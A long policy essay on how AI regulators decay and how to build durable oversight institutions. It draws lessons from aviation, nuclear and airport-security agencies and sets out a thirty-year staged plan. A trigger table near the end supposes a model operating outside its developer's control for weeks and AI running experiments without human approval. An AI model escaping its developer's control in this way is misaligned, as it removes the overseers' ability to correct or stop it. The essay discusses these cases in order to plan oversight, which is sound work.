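An AI regulator founded in 2030 will be eleven years old when the medium-term range begins and twenty-six when it ends. Few of its founders will still work there, and at some point it will probably stop doing its job properly. How much that matters depends on how often it happens and how long it lasts:

Share of time in working order = T / (T + R)

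If an institution works well for an average of 20 years before a serious failure, and people take an average of five years to notice and repair the failure, the institution works well 80% of the time. Doubling the 20 years to 40 raises that to 89%, and cutting the five years to two raises it to 91%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that noticing decay early deserves as much effort as preventing it.

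### Five kinds of decay

| Kind of decay | Early sign | Where an outsider can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The share of departing senior officials who join a company they oversaw | Public career histories |
| Loss of expert staff | The share of technical posts that are empty, and the median experience of the people in the rest | Personnel statistics and freedom-of-information requests |
| Budget cuts | The regulator's budget divided by what the industry spends on developing models | Public budgets and company accounts |
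| Outdated rules | The share of the past year's serious incidents in which nobody broke a rule | Incident reports |
| Political reversal | The number of officials removed before their terms end, and how long draft rules wait for political approval | Official announcements |

A single year's figures mean little, so someone outside the regulator should start collecting them when it opens.

Capture is the hardest of the five to recognise because it seldom involves bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies usually have more influence over regulators than the public does, because each decision matters a great deal to the companies and very little to any one member of the public. Officials also depend on companies for information, talk to them every week and may hope to work for them, so even an honest official can come to see every problem as the companies do. But a regulator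 may side with a company simply because it thinks the company is right, so a pattern of decisions over several years is better evidence of capture than any single decision.

### How American aviation became so safe

On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The pilots had been responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. American air traffic had more than doubled since World War II, yet the government had done little to prevent such collisions, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Brief History*.

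Four months before the collision, President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to plan improvements. In May 1957, Curtis recommended creating an independent aviation agency by 1959. *Air Law*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, says it took several major accidents, including two collisions between civil and military aircraft in 1958, to make Congress act. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill in May 1958, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act in August. As with American drug law, disasters affected the Act's timing more than its design. The Act moved air traffic control out of the Department of Commerce, where two of the current AI proposals would put their regulator.

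Investigating major accidents remained the job of a separate board rather than the new agency. In 1967 Congress gave that job to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which became fully independent of the transportation department in 1975. The NTSB works out why a crash happened and recommends changes, including changes at the FAA, but it cannot make rules or fine anyone.

Crash investigations miss mistakes that don't cause a crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountain, killing 92 people. A United crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The FAA set up a scheme for reporting such mistakes in 1975, but pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing them, and the FAA waives penalties for most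 unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

In the late 1990s, the FAA began introducing similar schemes of its own, which by 2018 covered pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew who landed on a taxiway in 2017 and reported it themselves. They explained that the only lights they could see were on the taxiway, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights.

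The FAA and the industry also formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997, which uses such reports to choose safety measures that airlines adopt voluntarily. The team aimed to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 80% in ten years. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) put the fall at 73%, short of the target, while the FAA gives 83% for 1998 to 2008. The FAA attributes some of the fall to new aircraft and regulations. Deaths per passenger fell by 95% over the twenty years to 2018, but crashes are so rare that one bad year can change such figures a lot.

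In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other there 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about thirteen times a day. FlightGlobal reports that these figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time. The FAA was also supposed to review helicopter routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had, according to Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds*.

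The NTSB concluded that the probable cause included the FAA's placement of the helicopter route and its failure to review the route and act on warnings. An investigator who worked for the FAA would have found that conclusion much harder to publish.

### The two 737 MAX crashes

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's own employees certify work on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself.

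Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know it existed. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two accidents.

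The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, describes how delegation failed. In 2013, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016, a company representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensors, but only inside Boeing. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than ten when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

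The committee blames regulatory capture, and some of its evidence supports this explanation. FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected. In a draft staff survey from 2020, 49% of respondents doubted that anyone would address safety concerns, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much. If the FAA had published such a survey every year, outsiders might have seen the problem before the crashes.

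Capture explains only part of what went wrong with the 737 MAX. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during testing, and key FAA engineers never learned of the change, so they could not have objected to it however independent they were. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. Boeing and the FAA also suggested that the aircraft had complied with the rules. If so, two crashes within five months were strong evidence that the rules were out of date.

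The FAA had another chance to act between the crashes. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about fifteen fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after China, the European Union and Canada had.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, the FAA approves the employees who act on its behalf, and managers who pressure those employees can face penalties. The reform did not fix Boeing's factories. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, and the NTSB later criticised both Boeing and the FAA's oversight. By September 2025, the FAA was again letting Boeing certify some finished aircraft itself.

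AI regulators will face the same choice, because most of the people who understand a new model work for its developer. Delegating to the developer is tolerable if it must disclose every change that affects safety, and if the people who sign on the regulator's behalf answer to the regulator. The licensed signatory described earlier should therefore be able to contact officials without a manager's permission.

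### When a government changes its mind

In 1975, the United States made the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for regulating nuclear safety, so that the people promoting nuclear power would no longer judge its safety. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to weigh the benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, decide on any new reactor application within 18 months, rewrite its rules and cut staff in some areas.

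The administration has a serious case for reforming the NRC. According to its executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), companies completed 133 reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, which gives it little reason to hurry. Blocking a reactor also harms people if coal replaces it. And in 2024 Congress, with support from both parties, had already told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

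Critics doubt that the regulator was the main obstacle. In *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), safety advocates instead blame cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. A report for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, objects that the 18-month limit applies even to designs with no safety record (*Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025). The report also defends the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, which the order calls unscientific. It acknowledges that evidence about very low doses is uncertain, but argues that no alternative is better supported by data.

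Approvals have become faster. The NRC finished one construction permit review in 18 months instead of the planned 27, according to Power Magazine. But the review had begun about a year before the order, so the order cannot be the only reason it finished early.

Other changes at the NRC are more worrying than its speed, which does not prove that it has lost its independence. Camacho reports that Trump dismissed a Democratic commissioner, that the NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in a year, and that the White House now reviews significant draft rules before the public sees them. This review has also delayed a draft rule on fusion, which commissioners were ready to publish in May 2025 and which was still at the White House the following February. An elected government may reasonably choose a different balance between speed and safety, but if it does so in private, outsiders cannot tell which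 of the regulator's experts it overruled.

American regulators now have less legal protection from dismissal. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains that the ruling covers multi-member agencies that exercise executive power. Congress therefore could not protect the heads of an AI regulator from dismissal by giving them fixed terms.

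A statute could make political interference visible and slow by requiring the regulator to publish its experts' recommendation whenever a political appointee overrules it, and by letting outsiders sue if the regulator fails to carry out a legal duty. State and foreign regulators would also keep working when political control changes in Washington, which is another reason not to preempt all state laws.

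Sudden reversals also harm the industries they are supposed to help. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) points out that nuclear policies must last long enough for companies to build plants and repay investors. If the next president undoes the reforms, a reactor approved under today's rules may face new requirements halfway through construction.

### Acting before anyone knows enough

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and to look hard for evidence that those decisions were wrong.

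Legislators have several ways to keep a law correctable. Rule-making powers, which let a regulator change technical details without a new statute, work best for fast-moving technology. But they depend on the regulator's competence, and they do not help if the statute covers the wrong companies. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American judges have stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress needs to explicitly allow the regulator to change tests and thresholds.

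Review dates are meant to make an agency reconsider its rules, but the agency can skip the review, as the FAA apparently did with its helicopter routes. The law should therefore assign the review to an outside auditor if the agency misses the date.

Expiry clauses are the strongest tool because a rule ends if legislators do nothing. They work when everyone would lose from a lapse. The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time since 1992, because manufacturers want quick reviews and the agency needs the money. Expiry clauses work badly when the regulated companies can gain by waiting for the rule to expire. In July 2023, federal powers to inspect the security of about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants lapsed because one senator blocked their renewal, although the House had voted for it by 409 to 1.

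Every reopening also gives lobbyists another chance. In December 2025, the NRC announced expiry dates for a group of rules that it mostly considered obsolete, including the rule that new reactors must be able to survive the impact of a large airliner. The NRC withdrew the proposed expiry date for the airliner rule after strong objections, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC updates* (2026). Some of the remaining rules will expire automatically on 8 January 2027, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes. Public comment saved the airliner rule only because enough people were paying attention. In Europe, reopening the AI Act led to a delay in duties for high-risk systems.

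Suppose each reopening has a 10% chance of seriously weakening a rule. A rule that legislators reopen every year then has a 21% chance of getting through fifteen years without being seriously weakened, while one they reopen every five years has a 73% chance. But AI tests can stop being useful in less than two years. Legislators should therefore rarely reopen the legal powers behind the tests, but let specialists replace the tests often.

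### Design choices for AI

The office that regulates AI developers should not also investigate serious incidents, because its own oversight may be partly to blame. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would report incidents to the Under Secretary who oversees them. A separate board, with a legal right to logs, model weights and interviews, could examine the conduct of both the company and the regulator. The regulator should have to respond publicly to each of the board's recommendations within 90 days, as the transportation secretary must for recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board.

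Congress should create the board by statute. President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order, modeling it on the NTSB, and in 2024 it published a report that severely criticized Microsoft's security. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese attack on American telephone companies. A statute would have kept the board in existence and required it to continue investigating, though it would not have protected the members from dismissal, since President Trump has also dismissed members of the NTSB.

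A neutral body should also run a confidential reporting scheme for near misses. It would be harder to keep confidential than NASA's, which receives about 100,000 reports a year. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a report about an unusual training run might identify its author to colleagues, so AI engineers would need legal protection from retaliation as well as anonymity. Immunity from penalties should cover only the person who reports an honest mistake, so that a company cannot protect itself by having an employee report its misconduct.

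To keep expert staff, the regulator needs to be exempt from civil-service pay scales, as several American financial regulators are. Two hundred specialists at $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year, less than the $100 million that the June draft of the FRONTIER Act authorised. Many would still earn less than they could at a developer. Some would accept that for interesting work and early access to models, but they would leave if political appointees ignored their findings.

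The evidence on officials who move to industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that government lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for private law firms had generally been tougher in their earlier cases, perhaps to advertise their skill. A lifetime ban on joining a developer would also put off most of the people an AI regulator needs. A better rule would bar former officials from dealing with the regulator on a company's behalf for two years, as Congress did for some FAA inspectors in 2012. Recruits from a developer should sell their shares in it and stay off its cases for two years.

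Finally, the statute should say when each part of the system comes up for review and what happens if nobody acts:

| Part of the system | Who changes it, and when | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | A technical office, as soon as they wear out | Passing the old test no longer counts as evidence of safety |
| Pass marks | The regulator, every two years | The mark lapses, and developers must justify each model under a permanent general duty |
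| The compute threshold for coverage | The regulator, every year | It falls by a fixed percentage, because better methods need less computing |
| Powers to demand information, inspect and stop a release | The legislature, after an outside review every ten years | They continue |
| Emergency powers over the whole industry | The legislature, every two years | They lapse |

Emergency powers should expire because a government could abuse them, for instance by stopping every developer except a political ally. For the other parts, companies should gain nothing from delay.

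## Ordering the work over thirty years

A programme that starts in January 2027 will be five years old at the end of 2031 and thirty at the end of 2056. Experts and political attention are scarce, so its planners have to decide what to build first. They can use earlier institutions to estimate roughly how long each part will take.

### Lead times

In this table, an institution has "worked" once it has done its main job in a hard case or clearly changed behaviour across an industry.

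| Precedent | Begun | First legal power | Worked by | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA rules | 1971, first warning | 1976, through conditions on federal grants | 1975, after scientists kept to the pause | 4 |
| US-Soviet missile inspections | About 1981, start of talks | 1988 | 1988, first inspections | 7 |
| INPO (nuclear peer review) | 1979 | None of its own | About 1989 | 10 |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | 1997 | None | About 2007, with the risk of death down by 73% to 83% | 10 |
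| American boiler code | 1911 | 1916 | 1924, with 20,000 stamped boilers | 13 |
| Public accounting | 1887 | 1896 | 1917, first members suspended | 30 |
| IAEA | 1946, first plan for control | 1961 | 1992, false North Korean figures detected | 46 |
| FDA | 1906 | 1906 | 1962, thalidomide kept off the market | 56 |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | 2021 | 2025 for duties, 2026 for enforcement | Not yet | More than 5 |

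The eight finished cases took a median of about 12 years. The five that took 13 years or less all used power that someone else already had, such as the NIH's grants or the states' boiler inspectors. The FDA, the accountants and the IAEA took much longer because they had to win new powers from legislatures or governments, often one at a time. An AI body will probably work sooner if it starts inside an existing department, or is backed by public contracts and insurers, than if it waits for its own statute.

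These figures are too optimistic, because people remember the institutions that survived. Of 561 international organisations that governments created between 1815 and 2005, 218 no longer existed by 2015. Two failures from earlier sections also belong in the sample: the American licence for software engineers, and the voluntary ban on implanting edited embryos. If they count as taking longer than anything in the table, the median rises from about 12 years to about 22.

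Founding dates are also partly a matter of choice. The boiler code took 13 years counting from the drafting committee of 1911, but 58 counting from Hartford's opening in 1866. Anyone who quotes a single lead time should name the events that start and end it.

IRC (2011), a water and sanitation organisation, reports a World Bank finding, about countries recovering from violence, that weak national institutions typically need 15 to 30 years to become resilient. The World Bank notes that most of Europe and Japan rebuilt quickly after the wars of the mid-20th century because they had a long institutional history. The countries with frontier developers have working courts and civil services, so they should be able to make a single agency resilient in less than 15 years.

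### What governments have built in a year

Two months after the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to put federal screeners in every major American airport. In January 2002 it had 13 employees, according to Brookings' *Still searching for airport security*. By mid-July, the TSA had only 2,475 of the 33,000 passenger screeners it needed, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The TSA still met the November deadline at all 429 airports.

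Government Executive's *Security Sweep* (2003) describes how the new TSA relied on the FAA's training academy, payroll centre and teaching materials, and on contractors for recruitment and training. The law also exempted the agency from federal hiring rules. A team wrote job descriptions and tests in one month, work that usually takes a public body six months. But screeners needed only about 110 hours of training, or roughly three weeks, and learning to evaluate a frontier model takes longer than that.

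Hiring so quickly was expensive. The main hiring contract grew from $103 million to $700 million, partly because officials doubled the number of recruits after signing it. The TSA also let some screeners work before anyone had checked them for a criminal record, and contractors left more than 500 boxes of background documents unprocessed for months, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004). In May 2003, more than half of the screeners still had at least one check outstanding. The agency substantially cleared the backlog that October, almost a year after meeting its hiring deadline.

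Britain built its AI institute almost as quickly. In April 2023 the government announced the taskforce that later became the institute, according to Computer Weekly. When the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, its host department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports that by February 2024 the institute had recruited 23 technical researchers and begun testing models before release. The department already provided accounting and administration, outside groups such as METR's predecessor helped with the tests, and the leading companies had promised access to their models. In May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 staff and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

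Britain skipped the step of giving its institute a legal right of access to models, and this allowed the institute's testing to be interrupted in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had tested them. Anthropic did not share Claude Mythos 5.1, although the institute had already tested GPT-6 Astra, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. In October the administration reversed its request, according to a newspaper report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and testing resumed. The interruption was short, but a foreign government had caused it with a request and ended it just as easily.

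Money and a deadline can produce staff, offices and tests within a year, but they don't produce legal authority or a record that people trust. An agency built in a hurry will later have to add whatever it left out. Planners should decide in advance which checks they can postpone. An AI regulator should not postpone vetting staff for conflicts of interest and espionage, because its employees will handle secrets worth billions of dollars.

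### What depends on what

Measurement and staff come first, reporting and audit next, and approval powers after that, because the power to refuse a release depends on the earlier work. A refusal has to hold up in court, so the regulator needs a test that independent experts accept. To validate the test, researchers have to run it on many models and compare the results with what those models later do. That takes access to models, several years of incident reports, and people who can interpret both.

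International verification has similar requirements. A government cannot credibly promise another country that its companies will declare their large training runs unless it can make them do so. Both sides also need instruments they trust, and they can develop that trust only by testing them. Engineers should start small trials immediately, but a treaty with inspection rights has to wait for the results.

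If the first standards committee meets in 2027 and a standard takes five to ten years to reach general use, the standard will be ready between 2032 and 2037. Writing an approval rule and winning the first court case might take another four years, so an approval power that has been tested in court would exist between 2036 and 2041. Starting the committee three years late would delay all of this by three years, however much money legislators added later.

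Regulators should get the power to issue a narrow emergency order, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, early on, because it needs much less science than a system of approvals. It will be clumsy at first, but without it a regulator that finds an imminent danger can only ask the developer to stop.

### The staged plan

| Years | What to build | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 (2027–2031) | A testing office with its own budget and pay scale; duties to report incidents and internal use of models; protection for employees who report dangers; an independent accident board; standard test methods; the emergency order; a joint trial at one American and one Chinese data centre | The office finds most of the faults that outsiders have planted in a test model, and has fined a developer for a missing or late report |
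| 5–15 (2032–2041) | Auditors whom a public body assigns and pays; a licence for the engineer who signs off a release; a waiting period before release, then approval for one danger at a time; mutual inspection among a few countries | A developer has changed or delayed a major release because of an order, and the order has survived both a court challenge and a change of government |
| 15–30 (2042–2056) | Approval for every severe danger with a reliable test; a profession that disciplines its own members; treaty inspections that can look for undeclared data centres | Inspectors find a hidden training run that one government has staged as an exercise, and the regulators repair a fault that an outside review found in their own work |

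Each test of completion requires an event that a company or government would rather avoid. A country could pass every statute in the first row and still fail that row's test, in which case planners should delay the second stage. Giving approval powers to an office that cannot find a planted fault would mostly result in official approval for dangerous models.

The plan allows thirty years for work that could take twenty under optimistic assumptions, because at least one election, court ruling or budget cut will probably set some part of it back by several years.

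### If transformative AI arrives in 2031 or in 2045

Finished institutions would have to meet six requirements. If the plan runs on time, this is how far they would have got:

| Requirement | Arrival in 2031 | Arrival in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of dangerous capabilities | Partly, from company reports and the testing office | Yes, and also from auditors and licensed engineers |
| Judge them against a written threshold within weeks | For one or two dangers | For most known dangers |
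| Halt training, use or release | By emergency order, perhaps never tested in court | Yes |
| Bind every frontier developer in every country | No | Only at declared data centres in a few countries |
| Revise tests as fast as models change | Yes, if the office may write its own | Yes |
| Survive a change of government | One American presidential election | Five |

In 2031, the testing office would have a fair chance of finding the model that can guide an attack on a water utility, but it would probably have no agreed pass mark, so the company could dispute the result. The emergency order might then hold the release for 45 days while both sides went to court and a developer in another country could release a similar model. With guesses of 60% for noticing the danger, 50% for judging it correctly, 40% for stopping the release and 50% for lasting compliance, the system would work 6% of the time.

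That is little benefit from five years of work, but it leaves out much of a half-built system's value. Its staff could advise a president who had days to respond, its incident records would show which safeguards had already failed, and its trial with China would have introduced the engineers whom each government needed to call. A half-built system can also do harm, because a developer could defend a reckless release by saying that government experts had tested the model. The office should therefore state publicly what it has not been able to check.

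For 2045, guesses of 90%, 80%, 80% and 70% multiply to about 40%. Compliance would then be the weakest step, because inspectors would check what countries declare and have little power to look for anything else. Counting chips may also be much less informative by then, as developers learn to train capable models with fewer of them. If planners could strengthen only one part of the second stage, it should be the international work, where an extra year of delay would be hardest to make up.

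The testing office, the reporting duties and the emergency order are worth protecting from budget cuts because they help on both dates. A full approval system helps only on the later date, but it will not exist in 2045 unless committees start on the science now.

### Building capacity before deciding how to use it

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI before they write detailed rules. They think transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody can predict what rules it will need, and that a government takes years to become able to regulate it well. They therefore want governments to spend heavily now on being ready to write and enforce rules. Their proposals include reporting duties followed by audits, protection for whistleblowers, better security for model weights, and a "reserve corps" of private-sector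 experts whom officials could call up in an emergency.

Much of this would take developers very little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule drafted under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, also favours policies that do well on many timelines.

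Winter and Bullock go further, arguing that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money and political capital on this because even a 5% chance of helping would justify it. A minister cannot use that argument to decide what to do first, because it would justify nearly everything on the list. Even if money is plentiful, only a few hundred people can evaluate a frontier model, and assigning them to one office keeps them from working in another. Legislators who spend a session on one bill also have less time for others.

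A harder objection is that capacity is of little use without authority. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. An expert office that discovers a danger could wait a long time for permission to act. The if-then rules they suggest would help, because legislators pass them in advance and they take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. For example, a law could impose a waiting period on releases once two independent laboratories had shown that a model lets untrained people attack a water utility. Companies that doubt such a model will ever exist would have less reason to oppose the law.

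Winter and Bullock do not want broader emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish companies it dislikes. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an apparent example. This danger is a good reason to limit an emergency order to one model and a short period, with quick review by a judge. But leaving the power out would also be risky, because a frightened government would then use whatever older and broader wartime powers it could find.

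### Laws ready for a crisis

After the attacks of 2001, Congress took 69 days to pass the law that created the TSA. If an AI disaster produces a similar rush, legislators will use the drafts they have. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that in September Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI and monitor what developers would need to build it. Bills from individual members rarely become law, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes, but a government that changes its mind could use the printed bill.

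The British government has no comparable text. In October, after the summer's incidents, it promised to consider stronger protections and ways to report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

A useful draft would specify the budget and hiring powers, which court hears appeals, and when emergency provisions expire. Its drafters should revise it every year and ask officials to rehearse with it. A rehearsal might reveal, for instance, that nobody in the department has authority to sign the order at the weekend.

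### When to change course

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent, and may become mostly redundant if progress stalls, but they do not say what evidence would show either. It is better to choose the signs in advance, because people will be reluctant to accept that time is short if they run a slow programme, or that there is more time if they have predicted disaster. The thresholds below are suggestions, useful mainly because an outsider could check them.

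| Evidence | Move effort towards emergency measures if | Move it back towards slow building if |
|---|---|---|
| Length of real company tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | It reaches a working day | It less than doubles in two years |
| Speed-up of AI research due to AI | Outside evaluators put it above threefold at two developers | It stays below twofold for two years while spending levels off |
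| Human control of development | A leading developer lets AI choose and run most experiments without human approval | Developers still need people to correct most long tasks |
| Serious incidents | A model keeps operating outside its developer's control for weeks | Incidents become rarer while reporting stays compulsory |

OpenAI's figure of about sixteen minutes is five doublings short of a working day. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach a working day in about twenty months, so the first sign could appear well before stage one ends. An outside panel should review the table every six months, and two signs in the same column would be enough to act on.

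In an emergency, planners should move testers, lawyers and diplomats to the immediate problem, but keep a small staff running the standards committees, training courses and inspection trials. Testers can return to their old jobs in a week, but a committee that disbands loses its members and much of what they had learned. If the alarm proves false, a new committee will have to start almost from the beginning.

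### Whether AI can speed up the work

If AI can do a researcher's job, it may also help to build institutions. A regulator could use it to read company filings, compare thousands of incident reports, write new test questions and draft rules. British government teams have already used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which they then fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Google DeepMind (2025) says that a tool British planners are testing converts an old planning document into usable data in 40 seconds, compared with up to two hours by hand. That is the developer's own claim, but even a much smaller gain would help.

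The effect on a whole project depends on how much of it AI can speed up. If a project takes time T, and AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, the new duration is:

T × (1 − f + f/s)

The EU's quality management standard took 41 months from request to citation. Suppose 40% of that time went on drafting, translation and sorting comments, and AI did this work 180 times as fast, as in the planning example. The standard would still take about 25 months, and an infinitely fast AI would save only a few more days. Most of the remaining time would go on waiting for people to read, object, bargain and vote.

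Some of those delays are useful. A comment period gives a small company or a charity time to discover that a rule would harm it. A court takes months partly because both sides need to answer each other, and a judgment that an AI wrote in a minute would not persuade the losing side. Trust also depends on a record, and software cannot shorten the years an inspectorate needs to build one. INPO needed about ten years of visits before its influence was clear.

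But the speed of political decisions varies. The bill that became the 1938 drug law sat in Congress for years and then passed within months of a disaster, so the delay came more from disagreement than from procedure. AI could help at such moments by keeping drafts up to date and showing legislators what each amendment would change. It might also ease one cause of disagreement between governments if it could inspect a data centre and report only whether a training run had broken the rules, without revealing how the model worked. The governments would first have to trust the inspecting system, which would take years of joint testing.

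Regulated companies will have the same tools, and probably better ones. American agencies have to respond to significant comments on a draft rule, so a developer's lawyers could use AI to write thousands of pages of comments that officials must answer. A regulator should also use models from several suppliers, so that it doesn't rely on a developer's own model to examine that developer. It should run the models on its own computers and test whether they find planted faults, as it would test a human auditor.

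AI that can halve the time it takes to write a standard will probably also shorten the time before transformative AI arrives. Institutions benefit only if they speed up more than the technology does, which is unlikely wherever people have to vote, litigate or learn to trust one another. A prudent planner would halve the time allotted to drafting and testing and leave every other duration unchanged.
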